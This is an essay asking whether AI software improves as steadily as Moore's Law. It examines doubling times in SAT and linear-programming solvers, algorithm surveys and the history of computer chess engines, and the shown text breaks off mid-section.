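# Does AI software improve as steadily as Moore's Law? The evidence from computer chess and other benchmarks

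## What a Moore's Law for AI software would have to show

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, the tiny switches that do its calculating, doubles about every two years. The pattern has lasted so long that forecasters treat it as the standard case of steady technical progress. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on it to assume both that chips will keep delivering more calculation per dollar and that AI software, meaning the methods and data behind AI systems, improves at a similarly regular rate that can be projected for decades. The evidence on chips is extensive, but there is much less on software, and the longest consistent record of software progress comes from computer chess.

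### The law for hardware

Moore's Law started as a remark about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each component cheaper, until so many chips are defective that the saving disappears. At any given time, there is therefore a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He wrote that it had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, he extrapolated from only five data points.

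Ten years later, Moore was at Intel and his forecast had proved correct. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) broke down the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959. Bigger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100, the largest of the three, to "circuit and device cleverness", largely ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected cleverness to contribute only one more factor of four, so he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. This precedent is slightly awkward for anyone who hopes that ingenuity compounds indefinitely, because Moore expected it to run out while lines kept getting finer.

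Intel's *Press Kit* now states the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The engineer Carver Mead coined the law's name, and the industry soon treated it as a schedule. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, with engineers under pressure to produce each year's breakthrough on time. The industry still plans this way. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes a roadmap from Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, with targets out to 2038. So some of the law's steadiness comes from people agreeing on a pace and working to keep it. A software law would need a similar mechanism or some other reason for steady improvement.

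AI developers buy calculation rather than transistors, and its growth has been less steady. The economist William Nordhaus (2001) estimated in *The Progress of Computing* that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 1.6 years. But AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* breaks down his figures and shows growth below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980. Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computation was still falling fast, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

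By late 2026, transistor counts had fallen behind the two-year doubling of Moore's Law. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, compared general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 with that rate and concluded that the law is "definitely slowing". His data come from a public database that he built with colleagues at MIT, whose release he announced that November in *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026). The trend in cost looks worse. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calculates that inflation of 4% a year raises prices by 8.2% over two years, so if transistor density rises only 7% in that time, each transistor must cost more. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites an analysis in which the cost per transistor has not fallen for over a decade.

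AI developers have nonetheless kept getting more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) from 2006 to 2021. For AI chip purchases from 2023 to the end of 2025, it estimated growth of 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still lists that figure. The two figures don't show an acceleration, because the older one gives every chip model equal weight and uses 32-bit arithmetic, while the newer one weights chips by what buyers spent on them and adjusts for precision.

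Calculation has kept getting cheaper, even if transistors haven't, mostly because designers have specialised the chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that Nvidia's datacentre GPUs doubled their speed in 16-bit arithmetic every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025. Launch prices rose 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, at 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years. From 2016 on, Nvidia added native 16-bit arithmetic and special units for multiplying matrices, which raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Some of this progress cannot go on for long, because it comes from using shorter numbers and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, a number can only be shortened by so many bits.

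### Putting software on the same scale

Software has no transistors to count, so researchers measure its progress by how much less hardware it needs to achieve the same result. Software progress is any improvement in a computer system's performance that does not come from more or faster hardware. In AI, this includes gains from better training data. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from better methods, but many papers use the term for all software progress.

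Gains in different kinds of AI software can be measured in compute, the amount of calculation used. For neural networks, researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For chess programs, they often count the positions searched. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. In a February 2026 guide, Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "compute efficiency gain" and multiplies it by the compute actually used to get effective compute. A lab that acquires ten times the compute and a method five times as efficient has 50 times the effective compute it had before.

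Actual compute has also grown quickly, mostly because of higher spending rather than Moore's Law. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip price-performance, that increase in spending would raise compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold figure.

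The doubling time is the time in which efficiency doubles, or equivalently the time in which the compute needed for a fixed result halves. If efficiency doubles every T years, then after t years the total gain is G = 2^(t/T), and rearranging gives

T = t / log₂(G)

In an invented example, a program from 2010 takes 6,400 hours to solve a scheduling problem, and a better program from 2020 solves it on the same machine in 100 hours. The newer program is 64 times faster, which is six doublings, so the doubling time T is 10/6 years, or 20 months. That is equivalent to a speed gain of 52% a year.

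The formula uses only the first and last points of the record, so it can hide large changes in the rate of improvement between them. Suppose a program from 2012 had already cut the time to 200 hours. Then the average of one doubling every twenty months would combine five doublings in the first two years, about one every five months, with a single doubling in the next eight years.

Taking logarithms does have an advantage, because large errors in the total improvement have little effect on the doubling time when the record is long. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates that computers had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. Those totals differ 45-fold, but they amount to about 41 and 46 doublings, so the doubling time changes by only about an eighth. Over a two-year record, the same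 45-fold disagreement would make the estimate worthless.

Ho notes that the simple picture also assumes a new method saves the same multiple of compute at every scale. If the saving grows or shrinks as systems get bigger, "five times as efficient" means little without the amount of compute at which it applies.

### What a chess rating measures

Chess has its own unit, the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player leads an opponent by D points, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

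E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | What that means over a long match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.640 | 64 points from every 100 games |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 points for each point conceded |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | about 316 points for each point conceded |

The formula does not separate wins from draws. A score of 64 out of 100 could be 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A rating also means nothing on its own, because adding 500 points to every player's rating in a pool would leave all the predictions the same.

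Converting an Elo gain into a compute-equivalent gain also requires knowing how much the older chess engine (a program that chooses moves, usually by searching ahead) would improve with more compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new engine leads an old one by 200 points on equal hardware. If the old engine gains 50 points from each doubling of compute, it needs four doublings to catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain is 16-fold. If it gains only 25 points per doubling, it needs eight doublings, and the gain is 256-fold.

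### Why the rate matters

A rate of software progress is most directly useful for AI timelines, which forecast when systems will reach some level of ability. If a forecaster thinks a capability needs a certain amount of compute with today's methods, the expected date depends on how fast software progress reduces that amount. Ho gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, whose original median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

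The rate of improvement also affects how long a lead lasts. If efficiency triples every year and the improvements spread, a follower can match a three-year-old model with a twenty-seventh of the original compute. If efficiency grows 40% a year, the follower still needs more than a third of the original compute. At the faster rate, dangerous capabilities would take far less compute to reproduce soon after they appear.

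AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Whether this feedback loop would last depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of doublings in efficiency that come from each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the usual models, progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the loop dies out if r is below 1. According to Ho, published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and depend heavily on the rate of software progress the analyst uses. They also leave out the possibility that many gains appear only when training compute grows, in which case a shortage of chips could hold the loop back.

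### Five tests

The record of hardware progress suggests tests for software progress. Moore's Law itself passes some of these tests only if they are applied a little loosely, so it would be unfair to hold software to a standard that chips never met.

1. The unit of output has to stay fixed. A component on a chip counted for much the same in 1975 as in 1965. AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score models, tend to wear out: as Ho points out, models reach the top of the scale too soon for any one benchmark to cover a long period.

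2. The record should run for several decades. Short records mislead even when the data are good. On Epoch AI's figures, AI chip price-performance grew about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which implies a doubling time of 12 years. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

3. The rate should be roughly constant. For "roughly", hardware offers a yardstick: the doubling time in Nordhaus's series went from more than 2.6 years in the 1960s and 1970s to about 1.2 years after 1980. A software trend whose doubling time varies by a factor of two is therefore in respectable company, and one that varies by a factor of ten is not much of a law. Even for hardware a constant rate is open to dispute. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that the data could not rule out doubling times that shorten as the decades pass.

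4. The result should not hinge on the analyst's choices. In Epoch AI's older GPU data the doubling time is 2.07 years for chips common in machine learning, 2.46 years for all chips and 2.95 years for the best-value chip of each month, while earlier studies by others ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. That spread is a nuisance, but most forecasts could live with it. For language models the uncertainty ranges that Ho collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

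5. The trend should forecast data that the analyst did not use in fitting it. Almost any record of improvement will look like a decent exponential after the fact. Moore's 1965 line did better than that, since it held for ten years beyond his five points, and when he changed the slope in 1975 he did so in advance and gave a reason.

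## Choosing a long record: solvers, factoring and textbook algorithms

Outside games, the longest records of software progress come from problems that mathematicians can state exactly. A correct answer from 1990 is still correct, so anyone who has kept an old program can time it against a new one on the same machine. Some of these programs also have paying customers, which gave their developers a reason to improve them for decades.

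### Problems with exact answers

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. A formula with n variables has 2^n combinations of values, so trying them all is infeasible even for 100 variables.

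Linear programming is a way of planning with limited resources when every cost and every limit is a sum of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. A refinery might use it to find the cheapest mix of products that meets its orders without exceeding its supply of crude oil. The first such problem to be solved, in 1947, had 77 variables and 9 constraints and took 120 person-days (Bixby 2017, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*). Robert Bixby helped create CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading commercial solvers.

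Mixed integer programming adds the condition that some quantities must be whole numbers, because an airline cannot schedule 3.5 aircraft. The usual method, branch and bound, first solves the problem as if fractions were allowed. If the answer includes 3.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into a version with at most three and a version with at least four, and repeats the process on each. It drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan it has found. Most of the skill is in keeping the number of branches small.

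For all three problems, researchers can time different programs on the same machine. The record for factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, is cruder. It tracks the number of digits in the largest number anyone has factored.

### A rough comparison with hardware

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected data on SAT, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation, game playing and machine learning. Katja Grace was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies risks from AI, and hoped the history of algorithms would show how fast a software mind might improve. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. This figure roughly summarises very uneven evidence, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated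 it only "with low confidence".

Her most careful data outside games came from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, whose organisers reused some of the problems. Across 189 repeated problems, the best time fell by about 19% a year, which halves it every 3.3 years. The average covers two very different periods, though. Times fell 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, so the doubling time of solver speed went from 5.0 years to 1.6. The organisers changed their processors in 2011, but Grace thought that the new ones probably explained only part of the difference. (Her summary gives a lower range for SAT, 5 to 15% a year, which sits oddly with her own tables.)

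Solving speed also improved more on harder problems, rising 24% a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds but only 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second.

The factoring record looks steadier, but it can't show how fast software improved, because nobody fixed the amount of computing allowed. The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 in about 2010. The computation that went into each record also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, so the trend combines better methods with faster machines and longer runs.

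For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report that argued for large-scale simulation. According to one passage, faster computers sped up simulations of model spin systems (simplified models of magnets) 1,000-fold between 1970 and 1995. Better theory and algorithms sped them up a further ten-million-fold, equivalent to a doubling every 13 months for 25 years. Grace suspected that the report's examples had been chosen because they showed progress.

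### Fields that people notice because they improved

Grace's suspicion applies far beyond physics. The algorithms people write about may be the ones that improved unusually fast, so a collection of published successes could overstate the usual rate of improvement. She therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems that researchers chose early more than problems they chose after seeing the results.

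Her SAT data include solving times that João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, had compiled for a handful of formulas to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times, although it is unclear what hardware he used. No solver from 1994 to 2008 could solve another of his formulas within the time allowed. Depending on the formula, an analyst could report a doubling time of less than two months or no progress at all.

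Advice to the US government had a similar problem. In 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its evidence came from linear programming. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tested whether such gains were typical. They took problems from 57 textbooks and grouped the algorithms into 113 "families", each made up of all the exact methods for one problem. They then used 1,137 research papers to trace when each family had improved.

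This is a much better way to choose a sample, though it may still favor problems with a history of clever improvements, since those give a textbook writer more to teach.

Sherry and Thompson measured progress by how the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the size of its input, n. They did not run any programs. One method might need about n² steps and a better one about n log n. For an input of 1,000 items, the better method reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100. For a million items the factor is about 50,000, and for a billion it is about 33 million. The "rate of progress" from the same discovery therefore depends on how much data the user has.

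About half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve?* compares exponential methods to guessing the combination of a lock, which is manageable with four dials but practically impossible with 50. Faster hardware helps little with a problem that size, but a method that avoids the guessing makes it practical to solve.

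| Size of input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Median doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 11.9 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, puts the improvement in hardware since 1978 at 50,000-fold. Their hardware data end in 2017, so this is about 32% a year over 39 years, or a doubling every 2.5 years. The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only when the input reaches about a trillion items.

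These yearly rates are averages that include long periods without improvement. One family of problems in the survey is how best to arrange a search tree, a structure for looking things up. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut this to roughly n³ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker cut it to n log n, which is still the best exact result. Because all the progress came in a single year, an annual average is of little use for predicting progress in any other year. Sherry and Thompson write that, in general, chips improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps.

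The steps have also become rarer. Researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Some families had already reached the theoretical optimum. In others, researchers may have used up the easier ideas or turned to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out.

### Old solvers on new machines

Step counts on paper leave out most of what makes a practical program fast. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) instead ran old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines, much as chess researchers swap engines between machines. The old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019. The old machine was a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the new one was a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

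| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best single old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Three old solvers combined | 87 | 124 |
| Best single new solver | 106 | 195 |
| Three new solvers combined | 124 | 198 |

The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 problems, slightly more than the 93 solved by the best old solver on the new machine. If a problem counts as solved when any of a side's three solvers solved it, the two sides tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. A tie is easier to defend than a lead for software, because each side had only three solvers and the new machine helped some far more than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

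The table also shows why it is hard to split progress into a software share and a hardware share. Compared with the old solvers on the old machine, new software alone solves 37 more problems and new hardware alone solves 37 more, but the two together solve 111 more. New software therefore adds 37 problems on the old machine and 74 on the new one. This may be partly because modern solvers suit modern hardware. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the three new ones on the old machine.

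The choice of problems also limited the result. Fichte and colleagues needed problems that old solvers could sometimes finish and that fit in 512 MB of memory, so they rejected some of the very large problems in recent competitions. The new solvers on the new machine also came close to the maximum of 200, which left little room to show a larger gain.

### From 43,000-fold to nine-fold

The 2010 advice to the US government relied on an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, which Sherry and Thompson quote in their draft. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms.

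The factor of 43,000 appears to come from an actual experiment. In November 2002, Bixby started the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a planning model with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. His slides track the run, which finished after 29.8 days. The 2003 version of CPLEX solved the same model on the same type of machine in 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster. The 82 years in the story is evidently a calculation, 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000.

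Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, asked the same question about the following two decades and got a very different answer. They found that linear programming software had become only about nine times faster on average, while they estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster. For each problem, they took the fastest of several solvers from around 2001 and the fastest of several from around 2020, and ran both on the same modern computer. They estimated the hardware gain by running identical old code on that computer and on a Pentium III. They call the software gain algorithmic progress, but it includes every improvement in the solvers' code.

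With the formula for doubling time, the two results are

Grötschel's example: T = 15 / log₂(43,000) = 15 / 15.4 ≈ 1.0 year

Koch and colleagues: T = 20 / log₂(9) = 20 / 3.17 ≈ 6.3 years

Someone who had projected Grötschel's rate forward from 2001 would have expected a gain of more than a million-fold by 2020.

The best evidence for how much of this gap comes from the choice of problem is an earlier study by Bixby, which Koch and colleagues summarise. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average across 677 linear programs, but more than 20 times faster on models with over 500,000 rows. Grötschel's example is close to that size.

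| Linear programs compared | Period | Software gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 1.0 year |
| Models with over 500,000 rows | 1997–2001 | more than 20-fold | less than 0.93 years |
| 677 models, average | 1997–2001 | 2.3-fold | 3.3 years |
| 56 models, average | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 6.3 years |

For the same solver over the same years, the doubling time is under a year on very large models and 3.3 years on the average model. That difference is roughly half the gap between the very large models' doubling time and 6.3 years, so the choice of problem matters a great deal but probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

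Much of the rest is probably a real slowdown. According to Bixby, people thought in the mid-1980s that linear programming software had improved about as much as it could. Then Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 paper on interior-point methods, which cut through the middle of the space of possible plans, led to much faster solvers. The older simplex method, which moves along the edges of that space, unexpectedly kept pace. Progress was fast across the field in the 1990s, but Bixby reports "little progress since 2004" in his slides. Most of the period that Koch and colleagues studied falls after that date.

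The rules of measurement also differ. Koch and colleagues averaged only over problems that the old solvers could finish within 24 hours, so they would have excluded a model like Grötschel's, which took the old software 29.8 days. The starting points differ too. CPLEX 1.0 was the first release of a new product, whereas the solvers of 2001 were mature, and Koch and colleagues used the best of them for each problem.

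### Integer programming and the unsolved cases

Mixed integer programming improved faster than linear programming after 2001. Koch and colleagues found an average software speedup of about 50-fold, or 22% a year, doubling every 3.5 years. That average covers only 105 of their 339 test problems, because the old solvers could not finish the others within a day, even on the modern computer. In the main benchmark collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, and the new ones solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average.

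A speed-up can't be measured directly on a problem that the old program never finished. Analysts often treat an unfinished run as if it had ended at the time limit, and sometimes multiply that time by a penalty. Koch and colleagues tried several of these rules on the same benchmark. A one-hour limit without a penalty gave a 37-fold gain, a 24-hour limit without a penalty gave 335-fold, and a 24-hour limit with a hundredfold penalty gave 8,125-fold. Over 20 years, these gains imply doubling times of 3.8, 2.4 and 1.5 years for the same software. Koch and colleagues sensibly reported the 50-fold gain and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

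Estimates for the older record differ even more. Bixby credits CPLEX with a 29,530-fold improvement in integer programming between its 1991 and 2007 versions. Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions, apparently on much the same models, and found an average gain of 67.9-fold, a result Koch and colleagues cite. Bixby appears to have multiplied the gains between successive versions, whereas Lodi compared the oldest version directly with the newest. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within the 30,000-second limit, and cutting off the other runs would hide much of the improvement. The doubling time is 1.1 years on Bixby's figure and 2.6 years on Lodi's.

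Bixby extends his series with Gurobi, for a total speedup of more than 1.3 million-fold since 1991, or 1.8-fold a year. He estimates that current software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a current machine by a factor of about 300, whereas the comparison for SAT was a tie. His figures deserve some caution because he had a commercial interest in solvers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) raises the same concern about a 21-year series of CPLEX and Gurobi releases, which Gurobi's chief executive analyzed. It also notes that the series looks smooth partly because it averages over many problems of different difficulty. Individual problems tend to go from unsolvable to solved suddenly.

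The gains may be getting smaller. Bixby's slides show a 43-fold improvement from the first version of Gurobi, released in 2009, to version 7. Gurobi's website advertises a 91-fold improvement since version 1.1, only slightly more than double the earlier figure. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures may come from different sets of models. Koch and colleagues also noticed that each new idea helps a smaller subset of problems, although every release still brought significant improvements. None of these rates is adjusted for changes in the number of people working on solvers.

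The recent use of graphics processors makes it harder to separate software progress from hardware progress. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. Graphics processors suit dense tables of numbers, but most planning problems consist largely of zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear programming now makes increasingly effective use of these chips. If an algorithm improves performance only on a new kind of chip, the gain comes from both software and hardware, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

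### The theoretical jumps of 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled two of the main theoretical questions about these problems. One concerned 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Researchers had until then lowered the exponent only gradually, with the best guaranteed methods needing about 2^(0.694n) steps in 1985, 2^(0.415n) in 1999 and 2^(0.386n) by 2018. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis found by its AI. As Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, it came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The exponent can now be made an arbitrarily small fraction of n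 for large enough formulas.

In theory this is an enormous jump, but "large enough" can mean too large for any computer. Suppose a new method needs 2^(100√n) steps. It would disprove the hypothesis, yet it would beat the 2018 bound only for formulas with more than about 67,000 variables. At that size both methods need around 2^25,900 steps, more than any computer will ever complete.

Practical SAT solvers had been improving without much help from these bounds. Between 1999 and 2018, the exponent in the bound fell by only 7%. Over roughly the same period, the solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested improved from solving 124 problems to solving 198 on the same modern machine. The bound covers the worst possible formula, but real formulas usually have structure that a solver can exploit.

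The other result was a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which OpenAI released on 24 November. Earlier polynomial methods needed more arithmetic steps when the problem's numbers had more digits. The new algorithm's step count depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. But commercial solvers mostly use fixed-length numbers, so removing the dependence on digits would not by itself make them faster.

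OpenAI's AI settled the other big problem in the same release. It showed that for some families of linear programs, even the shortest route along the edges grows faster than any polynomial in the program's size, so no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method efficient in every case. Simplex is still one of the main methods in commercial solvers because customers don't bring such cases.

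It is not yet known whether either result has made any practical solver faster. Finding out would require implementing the methods and comparing them with existing solvers on a standard set of problems, and the linear programming result was only eleven days old on 5 December.

Theoretical advances in optimization have not always produced faster solvers, and some took decades to do so. The ellipsoid method was a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, so it would count as a transformation by Sherry and Thompson's standard. Yet according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation has ever performed well in practice, and researchers got their striking results by returning to a form of simplex that lacks the theoretical guarantee. Karmarkar's interior-point idea was transforming commercial solvers within about a decade. Cutting planes, which are extra constraints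 that remove fractional answers in integer programming, took longer. Ralph Gomory published algorithms based on them in the late 1950s, but by Bixby's account commercial codes relied on good branch and bound until 1998, when developers worked through the backlog of theory.

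## Reading the chess and Go ratings since the 1950s

Chess programs have a longer record than any commercial solver. They have played complete games since 1957, first against people and later mostly against each other, and their results can be rated on a scale that human players already used. The rules stayed the same throughout, but computers got faster, so the rise in chess ratings reflects this as well as better programs.

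### How a chess engine chooses a move

A classical engine looks ahead at the positions that could follow from the current one, and scores the positions where it stops. The possible moves form a search tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. A ply is one move by one side. The rule for scoring a position is called the evaluation function. For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote this function by hand, as a formula that adds up the values of the pieces and adjusts for things like an exposed king or weak pawns.

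The engine then works backwards from the scores. It chooses the highest-scoring move at its own turns and assumes the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one. Deeper search usually produces better moves because a position that looks fine at the last ply searched may lead to the loss of a queen one ply later.

The computation needed to search a game grows exponentially with the number of plies searched. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with 10 possible moves per ply, where looking four plies ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six plies ahead takes a million. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search to eight plies would reach about 2.3 trillion positions.

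Alpha-beta pruning skips most positions without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found that move A leads to an equal game at worst. It then finds that Black's first reply to move B wins a queen. Black may have even better replies, but the engine doesn't need to look for them, because B is already worse than A. Pruning skips the most positions when the engine examines the best moves first. With perfect ordering, the eight-ply search needs about 3 million positions.

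Even then, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six (roughly the square root of 35), so doubling a machine's speed adds only about 0.4 of a ply. Programmers can also improve an engine by ordering moves better, skipping more of the tree or scoring positions more accurately. More accurate scoring usually takes longer, so the engine searches fewer positions in the same time.

### From pencil and paper to Stockfish 19

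Alan Turing wrote a chess program in about 1951 and had to work through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played complete games in 1957. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates the program at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level, but the figure comes from an unsourced chart in a book by Hans Moravec. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added alpha-beta pruning to their own program between 1959 and 1962. In 1967 another program, MacHack IV, drew one game and lost four in a tournament.

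The next big gains came from special hardware. Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built Belle, a chess machine with circuits that generated moves and scored positions. It won the world computer championship in 1980 and earned an American master's rating of 2250 in 1983. Accounts differ on whether Belle was the first machine to reach master level. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* credit Cray Blitz with doing so first, in 1981.

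IBM's Deep Blue took the same approach much further. According to Thompson and colleagues, it had 480 specialised chess processors and could examine 200 million positions per second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A six-game match is too short to establish a rating, and Deep Blue never played the rated games that would have given it one.

Programs for ordinary computers overtook people within a decade. Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list in 2006, when the highest human rating ever was Kasparov's 2851. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to a desktop program the same year, and people and computers have not played a major match since.

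Two later changes affected how engines score positions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero scored them with a neural network that it trained by playing against itself. It used more of its compute to judge each position and less to search many of them. AI Impacts reads AlphaZero's rating as just under 3500, from a small chart with unclear labels. In 2020 Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, replaced its handwritten scoring formula with an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) but kept its alpha-beta search. The Stockfish team explained when it released version 12 that this type of network came from shogi, or Japanese chess, and runs fast on an ordinary processor. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports the 130 points as an estimated gain over version 11.

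Stockfish was still the strongest engine at the end of 2026. It had a dominant win in the 100-game final of that year's Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The Stockfish team released version 19 in September, with a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions. In tests that Pohl (2026) completed by 5 December, the best development version was 15 points ahead of version 19.

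| Machine | Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, second version | 1978 | 5,000 |
| Belle, third version | 1980 | 160,000 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million |
| Stockfish 19 on one thread of a laptop processor | 2026 | 500,000 |

On one thread of the laptops that Pohl uses, Stockfish 19 examines 1/400 as many positions per second as Deep Blue did, yet earlier versions of Stockfish had passed every human rating by hundreds of points years before. The comparison is imperfect because Deep Blue's speed came from chips built only for chess. But it shows that positions per second are a poor measure of compute across different engines, because a Stockfish evaluation involves far more calculation than adding up pieces.

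### The straight line on the Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since 1984 by having them play each other in thousands of games at the slow pace of human tournaments. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for sudden jumps in the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It finds that a straight line fits the ratings well. The biggest exception to this "very regular progress" was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate.

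This steady progress may not come from software alone, because the association's "standard hardware" has become faster over time. Until about 2008, the programs ran on a 1,200 MHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory. Some then moved to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 with 2 GB. By the time of *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019), the newest test machine had eight cores running at 3.6 GHz.

The effect on the trend is simple to write down:

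Elo gain per year = (Elo per doubling of compute × doublings per year) + gain from software

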